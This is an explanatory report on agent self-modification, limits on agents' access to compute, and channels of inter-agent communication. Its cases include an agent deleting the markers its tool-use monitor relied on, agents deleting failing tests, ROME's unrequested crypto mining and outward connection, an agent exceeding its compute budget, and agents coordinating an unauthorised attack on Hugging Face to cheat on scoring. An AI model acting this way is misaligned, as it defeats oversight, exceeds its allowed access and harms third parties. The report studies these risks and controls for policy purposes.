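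| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Access to a cluster and pressure to use it, but no instruction to copy | Attempted to start copies | Attempts by more than half of the models |
| Zhou and Freeman, test of spreading | Open devices and a separate server for the large model | Installed a smaller model on each device | All eight devices in four of five trials |

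## Whether capable AI needs to modify itself

The small model in Zhou and Freeman's hardware experiment improved by reading notes from earlier instances, while its weights stayed the same. Whether that counts as self-modification depends on which part of a system has to change. An agent can access some parts much more easily than others.

### Four layers of change

An agent can improve through changes to its memory and instructions, its scaffold or its weights. A company can also train a successor. The table shows what a coding assistant that runs on a company's servers can do at each layer in 2026.

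| Layer | Example of a change | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and instructions | A note on how to run a project's tests | Writes notes routinely; needs the user's permission to edit instructions |
| Scaffold | A better tool for editing files | Could change it only if the user lets it edit the folder that holds the program |
| Weights | Retraining on last week's work | Nothing, because the weights are in the company's data centre |
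| Training of a successor | New code for the next training run | Nothing from a customer's laptop, though the company's own agents may help |

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine could open up all four layers but would have to set up the retraining themselves.

### Rewriting by proof

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that could rewrite any part of itself. He called it a Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how mathematical formulas can refer to themselves. According to *2006* (2007), Schmidhuber's later overview of AI, the machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and whatever it knows about its surroundings. It also starts with a utility function, a formula chosen by the user to score outcomes. Its proof searcher works through possible pairs of a proof and a new program.

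The machine switches to a new program *p* only when it has proved that

E[*u* | switch to *p* now] > E[*u* | keep searching],

where E[*u*] is the utility it can expect. Suppose the machine has an hour to answer as many questions as it can, and finds a program that works twice as fast but takes ten minutes to install. Switching would leave 50 minutes at double speed, worth 100 minutes at the old speed, so the machine should switch. With only 15 minutes left, switching would give it the equivalent of 10 minutes' work, so it should carry on as it is.

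Schmidhuber argues in *Gödel Machines* that each rewrite is the best available overall and can't trap the machine in a minor improvement, because the decision to rewrite accounts for any better program the machine might find later. This guarantee depends on the axioms being true and the utility function capturing what the user wants.

The larger difficulty is finding the proofs. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) say that nobody can prove that a change to a realistic system will help. For example, a testing tool designed for one setup can confuse a coding agent in another, even if adding the tool seems certain to improve the agent.

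Omohundro's argument that agents will want to improve themselves doesn't require proofs. An improvement to an agent helps it for as long as it runs, so even a small one can justify a lot of effort. An agent that doesn't understand its own workings therefore has a reason to study them. It also has a reason to avoid changes that would make it worse at achieving its goals, including most changes to the goals themselves.

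This reason is stronger the more work the agent expects to do. If a change takes *c* minutes to make and saves *s* minutes on each task, it saves time overall only after more than *c*/*s* tasks. The coding assistant would gain nothing from spending an hour modifying itself to save a minute on one README. The company that runs it in millions of sessions would gain a great deal from the change, but can make it without the assistant modifying itself.

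### Improvement through ordinary research

Drexler's account of AI progress starts from that second possibility. He accepts that I. J. Good's intelligence explosion is plausible, but argues that self-transforming agents have "no natural role" in the process, because AI research consists of many loosely connected jobs. One system might search for better network designs while others write benchmarks or lay out chips, and none has to be good at everything or modify itself.

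Drexler also rejects the idea that self-improvement would be simpler than research spread across many systems. Assigning all the research jobs to one agent doesn't make any of them easier, and it adds the requirement that a single system do them all and act independently.

He thinks the usual alternative, in which the developer updates the system, would also work better. A developer can collect data from many instances of a system, use it to build an improved version, test that version and send it to everyone. An agent that rewrote itself on one laptop could learn only from its own experience. If a developer replaced the old version automatically, people might call the arrangement self-modification, but no agent would have changed itself.

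On Drexler's account, preventing self-modification wouldn't necessarily slow progress. He says the pace of automated research could have no obvious limit, though he expects people to be able to control it. His argument doesn't rule out that self-modifying agents could also be useful, which researchers can test.

### Agents that rewrite their scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The agent uses a language model whose weights never change. An outer program keeps an archive of agents and repeats four steps:

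1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The outer program tests the new agent and keeps it if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from software projects, compared with 20 per cent for the original. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Some of the improvements were ordinary, such as replacing one passage of a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

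To test whether the self-modification mattered, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original agent making every change. Scores improved at first but soon levelled off, which suggests that the better agents were also better at finding improvements. The comparison doesn't show that agents must make the improvements themselves, since human programmers could have written the same features. The best agent did about as well on SWE-bench as the leading human-designed open-source agent.

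The improvements also worked with other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5 per cent with the evolved one. A developer could therefore let agents rewrite their scaffolds in a laboratory, check the result and give customers an improved version that can't modify itself.

Several groups have since changed how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well their descendants perform, since an unimpressive agent may lead to better ones. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) has agents compare several attempts at the same task before they edit their code, whereas earlier systems usually learned from a single failure. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes Group-Evolving Agents, in which two parents pool their code changes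 and test logs.

Other designs leave less of the system fixed. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its outer program. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a successor called Hyperagents also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, so it can improve without a separate search.

Scores have also risen. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists two newer systems as solving 34 and 47 of 60 SWE-bench tasks (56.7 and 78.3 per cent). With so few tasks, each score has a margin of error of more than ten percentage points. The systems also used different models, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from better methods of self-modification.

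Better weights have greatly improved results on the same benchmark. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that models went from solving a few per cent of SWE-bench tasks to nearly all of them within two years. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models can do well on coding benchmarks with simpler scaffolds, though they expect harder work will still need elaborate ones.

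### Models that write their own training data

Changing the weights is harder, because nobody can read a network's weights and see which ones to edit. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) instead has a model write its own training material. In this method, called SEAL, the model reads a short passage and lists things that follow from it. Ordinary training software then uses the list to adjust a low-rank adapter, the same kind of small add-on that Taalas allows on its chips. The model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. If the training helped, the researchers reward the model for writing that list, so it gradually learns to write more useful ones.

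The table gives the share of questions that a model with 7 billion weights answered correctly after studying one passage in different ways.

| Training material | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (frozen weights) | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own list, before it learned to write better ones | 39.7% |
| The passage and a list written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's own list, after it learned to write better ones | 47.0% |

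Retraining clearly helped, but the results were similar whether the model or GPT-4.1 wrote the training material. Zweiger and colleagues point out that a separate teacher model could write it. When the model was retrained on 200 passages at once, its own material had a larger advantage, with 43.8 per cent of answers correct compared with 39.4 per cent for GPT-4.1's.

They also tested a smaller model on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark. The model chose how to alter the example puzzles for practice and how to run the training. After learning to make these choices, it succeeded in 72.5 per cent of attempts, compared with none when it only had the examples in its prompt. But there were only eight test puzzles, and the researchers had selected ones they knew the model could solve with the right training.

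Even here, people decided most of how the model could change. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that a model could in principle write any program for updating itself, but that both studies let it choose only training data and settings. A fixed procedure carried out the rest of the update. SEAL is also slow, taking 30 to 45 seconds to test each proposed change. The model gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

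### Changes that weaken safeguards

Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in their main experiments, which they ran in sandboxes with time limits. In a smaller experiment, the language model sometimes falsely reported using a tool and even made up the tool's output. The researchers asked the agents to modify themselves to stop this.

To detect false claims, the researchers had the scaffold add special markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. Markers in the model's own text meant that it was only imitating a tool call. After two rounds of changes, one agent got a perfect score by deleting the code that added the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still invent tool results, but the detector could no longer catch them.

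The researchers had hidden the detector from the agents because agents cheated more often when they could see it. But the detector relied on markers from code the agents could edit. A company that lets an agent modify its own scaffold therefore needs to keep logs and permission checks where the agent can't change them.

Memory can also weaken safeguards. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested coding agents on requests for harmful code before and after they had built up strategies from earlier work, and found that their safety behaviour could get worse as memory accumulated. In one experiment, it stayed stable for many rounds, then collapsed at round 60. This suggests that a particular experience can trigger the change, so a company that tested an agent only when it was new could miss the problem.

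The same study found agents relying on shortcuts that had led to high scores. For example, a coding assistant whose notes show that users are happy when all the tests pass might start deleting tests that fail. Coding assistants already change their memory routinely, so their behaviour can change even if their weights stay fixed.

### How much AI research AI now does

AI companies report the largest changes in the training of successors. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much,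 which the company also thinks is somewhat too high.

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

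In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could achieve in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. They designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

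Anthropic says that choosing goals is still the main thing people do better, though it sees signs that this is changing. It looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude what it would have done. A second instance of Claude, which knew how each session had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, this doesn't mean that Claude usually has better judgement.

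All these figures come from a company reporting on its own work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. It thought the report's staff survey was of little use for judging the level of risk, partly because of the survey's size and wording. It also criticised the report for leaving out the possibility that AI greatly speeds up research before automating all of it.

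Even a large acceleration might not sustain itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep speeding up without more researchers or more compute. They call algorithmic efficiency *A*. It is higher when developers need less compute to train a model of a given ability. The rate at which *A* improves is *Ȧ*, and *C* is the capability of the models. An elasticity, written ε, is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates by itself if

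ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) > 1.

The first term measures how past progress affects the search for further improvements, which often get harder to find. The product measures the AI loop, in which better algorithms produce better models, which then help find better algorithms. Suppose the first term is 0.4 and the two factors in the product are 0.8 and 0.5. The total is 0.8, so the growth rate falls over time. If models became twice as useful for research, raising the 0.8 to 1.6, the total would be 1.2 and progress would speed up.

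Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. This estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it would be too high if engineers overestimate that help.

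The loop could also weaken if AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose two processes each use half the compute in training, and AI makes one of them so efficient that it uses almost none. Overall efficiency only doubles, because the other process uses as much compute as before. However, more capable models can bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute. Neither this loop nor the one through efficiency requires an agent to change itself.

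### What freezing an agent would cost

An operator could freeze a deployed agent by making its instructions, scaffold and weights read-only and deleting its memory after each session. A coding assistant whose model runs on a company's servers already can't change its weights, so the operator would mostly need to turn off its notes and protect a few files on the user's laptop.

The freeze would be incomplete as long as the assistant could write files. It could save a script in the project folder, where the next session would find it, or add advice to the README that it reads before a later task. To prevent this, someone would have to check the assistant's work for anything that changes how later sessions behave. Programmers often review the work already, but they may be looking for bugs and miss a note that a later session will treat as an instruction.

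The main drawback of preventing self-modification is that the agent can't learn on the job. Notes nearly doubled the success rate of Zhou and Freeman's model, so removing memory can make an agent much less capable. In SEAL, updating the weights raised accuracy on questions about a passage from 32.7 to 47 per cent. But the model could understand these passages when they were in its prompt, so an assistant with frozen weights could often make up the difference by looking the facts up. Freezing the weights would matter more where the material is too long for the prompt or the skill is hard to put into words, as the ARC puzzles suggest. Neither SEAL experiment followed an agent through months of real work.

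Developers could recover some of this learning by retraining centrally and releasing updates, as Drexler recommends. Customers would have to wait for each update, and the updates would include little of what an assistant had learned about a firm's private code. A milder restriction would keep the scaffold and weights fixed but let the agent save notes that the user can read and delete. The operator would then need to repeat its safety tests with realistic notes, because a test without them could miss a collapse like the one at round 60.

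A developer could still use frozen agents to build their successors. The agents could write training code and run experiments, and the developer could train the next model on records of their work. A rule restricting this would have to cover the developer's research, for instance by requiring people to approve each change to the training process. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can check it. It has added an automated Claude reviewer, which it says would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

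## Limits on how agents obtain computing power

An agent can do more if it runs on more hardware, even if its weights and scaffold never change. Its operator may provide the hardware, or the agent may pay for it or take it without permission. Different people control each of these routes, so a limit that blocks one may not affect the others.

### Where a limit can sit

Most agents get all their hardware from their operators. For example, *Agent Lightning v1.0*, a 2026 system for training agents, runs each agent as a separate job on a Kubernetes cluster. The operator decides how many jobs the cluster accepts and how much computing power each may use, and can require a person to approve anything beyond that. Such quotas are routine, but they have to apply to the agent itself, because an agent that works under an employee's login can usually start any job that the employee could.

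The simplest way to stop an agent from paying for hardware is to give it no bank card, account or cryptocurrency wallet. Some developers may provide one anyway. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that, with existing tools, an agent can already feasibly receive payments in its own wallet and spend them on compute. Providers' identity checks are the next barrier, and the models in RepliBench struggled with some of them.

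An agent might take computing power without permission by breaking into a stranger's computer or by using its operator's machines for something the operator didn't approve. The main limits on this are ordinary security measures, such as protecting passwords and blocking unnecessary network connections.

A licence enforced on the chip could limit all three routes. The chip would work only with a signed permit, which the issuer might renew every month. Someone who broke into a server could control its software, but the chip would slow down or stop once the permit expired. The chip would need to be well made, since an attacker who found a flaw in the permit check could use the chip without a permit.

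### Identity checks and chip controls in 2026

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would also have had to report certain transactions that could help foreigners train large AI models (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025.

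A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the threshold is roughly the maximum output of 750 H100 chips.

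Suppliers are therefore expected to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that if a data centre doesn't provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. These checks could make it harder for an agent to rent thousands of chips through a front company. But the rule is about competition between states and wouldn't affect an agent that rented one server.

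The legal basis for the rule is also unsettled. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the government had previously advised that export controls did not cover renting out computing capacity. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over such rentals, but Congress had not passed the bill by early December, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

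Controls on the chips themselves mostly concern where the chips are, and knowing a chip's location doesn't stop an agent from running on it. Nvidia will require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which helps to verify a chip's identity and location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, but that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for failing to comply. The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that a committee of the House of Representatives has approved it, but it was still a bill in December.

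| Limit | Route it affects | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quotas | Allotment | In routine use |
| Human approval | Allotment and payment | Available, if the operator chooses to require it |
| No payment credentials | Payment | Available, if the operator chooses to withhold them |
| Identity checks by cloud providers | Payment | Some providers make them; US rules cover large-scale access by certain foreign companies; a broader US rule was proposed |
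| Chip location checks | Mainly smuggling | Nvidia is introducing them for some customers; a US bill would require them |
| Licences enforced on the chip | All three | Proposal |

### How fast reinvestment could multiply an agent

If an agent can earn more than it costs to run, it can use the profit to pay for more instances. Suppose one instance costs $2 an hour, earns $3 and needs $720 to start another. Its profit is $1 an hour. If all the instances pool their profits and reinvest them continuously, the number of instances, *N*, grows at the rate

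d*N*/d*t* = *N*/720,

where *t* is the time in hours. Starting from one instance, this gives *N* = *e*^(*t*/720). The number doubles every 720 × ln 2 ≈ 499 hours, or about 21 days. A year has 8,760 hours, so one instance becomes *e*^12.17, or about 190,000.

Without pooling, each instance would have to save the full $720 itself, so the number of instances would double only every 30 days and reach 4,096 after a year.

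The growth rate is the hourly profit divided by the cost of starting an instance, so a small change in earnings can greatly change the number of instances. If each instance earned $2.50 an hour instead of $3, its profit would halve, and there would be about 440 instances after a year instead of 190,000. The table compares this with several limits.

| Case | Instances after half a year | Instances after a year |
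|---|---|---|
| No limit | 440 | 190,000 |
| Earnings of $2.50 an hour from the start | 21 | 440 |
| Hardware for at most 1,000 instances | 440 | 1,000 |
| A person approves at most 10 new instances a day | 410 | 2,200 |
| Agents may not hold money | 1 | 1 |
| Earnings fall as more instances compete | 305 | 995 |

A cap on hardware has no effect until the agent reaches it, which takes about 207 days for a cap of 1,000 instances. The number of instances then stays constant, but together they still earn $1,000 an hour. If they control that money, they can spend it looking for hardware that the cap doesn't cover.

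Human approval also has no effect at first. Once there are more than 300 instances, their profits would pay for more than ten new ones a day, but the approval limit holds growth to ten a day instead of letting the number double every three weeks. This assumes the reviewer doesn't start approving larger batches as requests pile up.

A ban on holding money works from the first hour, because the agent has nothing to reinvest. The profit goes to the owner instead, who after a year would have $8,760 from the single instance, enough to start another 12. If the owner reinvested the profit as it came in, growth would be the same as with no limit. The ban therefore prevents an agent from paying for its own expansion, but doesn't restrict copying by its owner.

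Falling earnings can stop an agent's growth even when no rule limits it. In the last row of the table, every instance lowers the hourly earnings of all the others by a tenth of a cent, perhaps because they compete for the same customers. The profit per instance is then 1 − *N*/1,000 dollars, which reaches zero at 1,000 instances. Unlike an agent stopped by the hardware cap, this agent has no surplus to spend on getting around the limit. If hourly earnings per instance fell below $2, the instances would lose money and the agent would have to shut some down.

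Higher hardware costs have the same effect. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that a rack of chips costing about $600,000 elsewhere sells for $2.8 million in China, where US controls restrict supply. If running costs rose in the same proportion, the instance in the example would cost more than $9 an hour and lose money from the start. Many legitimate services with similar earnings would also lose money.

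*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) uses a simulation to show how reserves and failures slow the growth of a group of self-copying servers. The servers are designed to share videos, rent their own hardware with Bitcoin and start new servers. They follow fixed rules and don't use a language model. Every 12 hours, each server checks its funds and, with the default settings, starts another only if it would still have enough for 90 days of its own running costs. A server that is about to run out of money sends what remains to the richest server it can find.

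Given €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers before the money ran out on day 153. With simulated income, it kept 40 to 80 servers running over 510 days, during which 268 started and 190 closed. Dogariu and Pouwelse also let each server pass on a slightly altered level of caution to the servers it started. They expected cautious servers to survive better when income paused, but found no such advantage. Less cautious servers multiplied faster in good times.

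The experiment used copies of the Bitcoin network and the server marketplace, so it tested whether the servers could manage money but did not test whether anyone would pay them. The servers also fetched updates from a single code repository, so whoever controlled it could have changed all of them, even though no person ran the individual servers.

The assumption that an agent can earn $3 an hour by itself is the weakest part of the reinvestment model. Wiblin (2026), discussing a METR report, describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had internet access, $5,000 and four days to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in four runs. Four days is a short time to start a business, so a longer test might turn out differently. But an agent with no income can spend only what someone gives it, as the servers did in the first simulation.

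### Agents that used compute without permission

The best-known case of an agent using compute in a way nobody asked for involves ROME, a coding agent built by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how the team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Early one morning, a firewall reported suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform huge numbers of calculations to earn digital coins.

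The team first suspected an intruder or a badly configured network. When the alerts kept coming, they compared the times with their training records. The unusual traffic consistently occurred during episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the team found in the logs that the agent had started the steps that led to it. The agent had not been asked to do any mining, and none of its tasks required it. In one case, the agent also opened a connection that could have given an outside computer access to a training server.

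This is good evidence that the agent's commands caused the traffic. There is less evidence about the mining itself. The team say the agent diverted graphics processors to mining, but they don't report how often this happened or how much currency it produced, and they didn't test why it happened. They call the behaviour a side effect of reinforcement learning, and Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes the mining as a way to get a higher reward. But the team don't show that mining increased the agent's reward.

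ROME also had permission to use the processors for its tasks, so it seems to have misused hardware that its operator had allotted rather than obtained more. Mined coins could in principle pay for extra compute, but the team don't report that the agent bought any. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), the team responded by tightening the restrictions on the model.

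*RSIGym* (2026) reports a clearer case of an agent exceeding its allotment, in an environment where agents do AI research on a fixed budget. In one run, Claude Opus 5 got around its budget, without being asked, by using the access that supported its own model to query other models. A monitoring agent noticed, and the researchers stopped the run after the agent had used only about six cents' worth of compute.

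An agent can seek extra compute without having a general desire for power. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge. Wiblin attributes the motive mainly to compute limits. Developers train agents to complete their tasks but give them limited budgets, so extra compute can help an agent finish. This fits Omohundro's claim that resources help with almost any goal, although the agent may have no use for them once the task is done. A quota can therefore give an agent a reason to get around it. Operators could weaken that reason by letting agents request more compute and by not penalising them for reporting that they have run out.

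### Hardware outside data centres

Limits at data centres don't cover the large amount of hardware elsewhere. An agent that broke into office servers, gaming computers or household devices wouldn't need money, an accepted identity or a licence to use them. The reinvestment model wouldn't apply either, because the agent would pay no rent.

The usual reply is that hardware outside data centres is slow. Zhou and Freeman's estimate supports this: two million captured household devices would do about as much work as 40 H100 chips. By comparison, Nvidia's location software alone covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Air and colleagues also point out that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and far more hardware than the models in their experiment. An agent that left the data centre might therefore have to use a weaker model or work very slowly.

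But some hardware that these limits don't reach is fast. Guan and colleagues' worm needed only one graphics processor to run its model, and many companies have machines with one. Smuggled chips are also as fast as legal ones, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that authorities believe billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips have reached Chinese buyers through other countries. Whoever runs those chips could set quotas for the agents on them, but the supplier's checks would no longer help.

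Data-centre limits are most useful against agents that need the largest models. If small models keep improving, agents will be able to do more on hardware that these limits don't cover, and preventing agents from taking over that hardware will depend more on how well its owners secure it.

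## Limits on how agents communicate with each other

A cap on each agent's hardware restricts a group of agents much less if they can divide up the work, which requires communication. Sotala listed better communication as one of the advantages of digital minds. How much better it is than human conversation depends on the channel.

### Four channels

Most agents send each other readable text. A subagent in Claude Code, for example, returns a written summary. The sender's model has to produce the summary one token at a time, and the receiver's model then processes it from the beginning. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of alternatives to text, calculates that one token conveys at most 15 to 17 bits.

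Agents also routinely communicate through shared files. A file can hold more than an agent can read at once, including code and data, and it remains available after the agent that wrote it has stopped.

Agents running the same model could also exchange its internal states. Before a model chooses a token, each of its layers produces a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers. Liu puts the raw capacity of one hidden state at more than 40,000 bits. The model also builds up a key-value cache, which holds two sets of numbers per layer for every token processed. OpenAI's servers keep this kind of intermediate result between Codex requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cache takes up about 131 kilobytes per token, so 1,000 tokens that fill 4 kilobytes as text produce a cache of 131 megabytes. Using caches as messages between agents is still at the research stage.

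The channel with the highest capacity is the weights themselves. During training, companies routinely average the weight changes from *n* copies of a model, as Hinton described:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) + (Δ*w*₁ + Δ*w*₂ + … + Δ*w*ₙ)/*n*.

Deployed agents like the coding assistant don't do this, because their weights stay fixed.

### Hinton's comparison

Hinton thinks this averaging is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. People have to pass on what they know in sentences. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each holds about 1.1 trillion bits, or as much as 11 billion sentences if a sentence carries about 100 bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits per second could send the file in under two minutes, while someone who spoke a sentence every five seconds would need almost 1,800 years to convey the same number of bits.

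The number of stored bits overstates how much useful knowledge is transferred. Suppose one copy of the model trains on a single new sentence. Training may alter every weight, so the update could also take up 1.1 trillion bits, but the other copies can't learn anything from it that they couldn't have learned from the sentence. Rounding each weight to 4 bits removes three quarters of the stored bits but usually far less than three quarters of the model's capabilities. The size of a cache can be misleading too. If the cache comes entirely from a piece of text, another copy of the model can rebuild it from that text, so sending the cache saves computation but adds no information beyond what is in the text.

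Averaging also works only between networks with the same architecture and compatible training. Two small networks that both work well might each have one unit that responds to cats and another that responds to dogs, but in the opposite order. Averaging their weights position by position gives two units that each respond partly to cats and partly to dogs, so the new network may be worse than either. Copies that start from the same weights usually avoid this problem if they don't train separately for too long.

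### The price of a text-only rule

An operator could require agents to communicate only in text that people can read. Experiments in which agents share internal states instead give some idea of what would be lost. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) built teams that use no text until the final answer. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver all run the same model, and only the solver writes text. Each agent feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input instead of choosing a token, usually for 40 to 80 steps. The software then places the agent's cache in front of the next agent's, layer by layer, so the next agent can continue as if it had done the earlier work itself.

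On average, these teams were 2.8 per cent more accurate than the same teams using text, and about four times as fast. In a second arrangement, in which specialists report to a summariser, accuracy rose by 4.6 per cent and the speed-up was similar. The teams also produced 71 to 84 per cent fewer tokens. The table gives some of the results for the first arrangement with Qwen3-8B, including total run time.

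| Test | One agent | Team using text | Team using internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.1%, 449 s | 92.3%, 1,739 s | 93.8%, 543 s |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 53.0%, 476 s | 75.0%, 1,923 s | 75.3%, 928 s |
| Short programs (MBPP+) | 64.8%, 1,064 s | 69.5%, 3,628 s | 74.6%, 1,275 s |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 39.9%, 813 s | 43.4%, 5,771 s | 45.5%, 854 s |

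The gains in accuracy are small and uneven, and they may not come from what the agents tell each other. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this by giving the receiving agent a cache from a different question. On standard tests with the Qwen models, the wrong cache changed accuracy by less than 2.8 percentage points, a margin set to match the gain that Zou and colleagues reported. On MedQA, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but using a cache from the wrong question lowered it by only 0.4. The receiving agent evidently needed a cache of the right form, but the contents hardly mattered.

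The cache's contents mattered a great deal when the sender knew something the receiver didn't. Cheng and colleagues showed the sender four made-up facts and asked the receiver about one of them, with four possible answers. Qwen3-8B was right every time with the correct cache and about a quarter of the time with an irrelevant one. It was also right every time when it got the facts as text in its prompt. The researchers included that condition only to check that the task was possible, but it shows that text is enough for short facts.

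*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) found that an overall result can hide opposite effects. On GSM8K, internal messages lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy by one point. Receiving any such message lowered it by 6.2 points, while content about the actual question raised it by 5.2. In a larger model, both estimates had the opposite sign. The samples were small, at 100 questions for one model and 60 for the other.

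The main cost of a text-only rule would therefore be time. Even the fourfold difference may overstate it, because the agents in these teams also think without words, and a rule about messages wouldn't have to forbid that. Sending a cache also takes time. Liu points out that it is worthwhile only if

time saved > set-up time + *S*/*B* + time to align and insert the cache,

where *S* is the size of the cache and *B* is the speed of the connection. A 131-megabyte cache takes about one second to send at one gigabit per second. That compares well with writing a 500-token message, which takes ten seconds at 50 tokens per second. Over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second, the cache would take 52 seconds, so the message would be faster.

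For now, the rule would not affect most products, since their agents already communicate in text. It would also have little effect where agents from different companies work together, because internal states rarely transfer between different models. Liu warns that two models can store numbers in the same format but with different meanings. Researchers have trained converters to translate between models, but Cheng and colleagues found no sign that the one they tested passed on the made-up facts.

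In return, people would be able to read what the agents tell each other. Zou and colleagues' system has a debugging mode that converts internal states into text, and Liu suggests sending a short written statement with each cache. But a reviewer who reads only the statement can miss a change to the cache. *KVMARK*, a 2026 proposal for watermarking caches, is designed to detect such tampering in transit, but a reviewer can't use a watermark to work out what the cache means.

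### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents coordinated a large attack using ordinary messages and files. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software, and had started tens of thousands of agents on separate tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of these agents used an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat on tasks they couldn't solve.

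The agents did things together that none could have done alone. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the board let them pool work and computing power from separate evaluations. Limiting each agent's compute therefore limited the group much less.

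Messages also changed what individual agents were willing to do. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused, then continued when another agent posted "GO". Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data.

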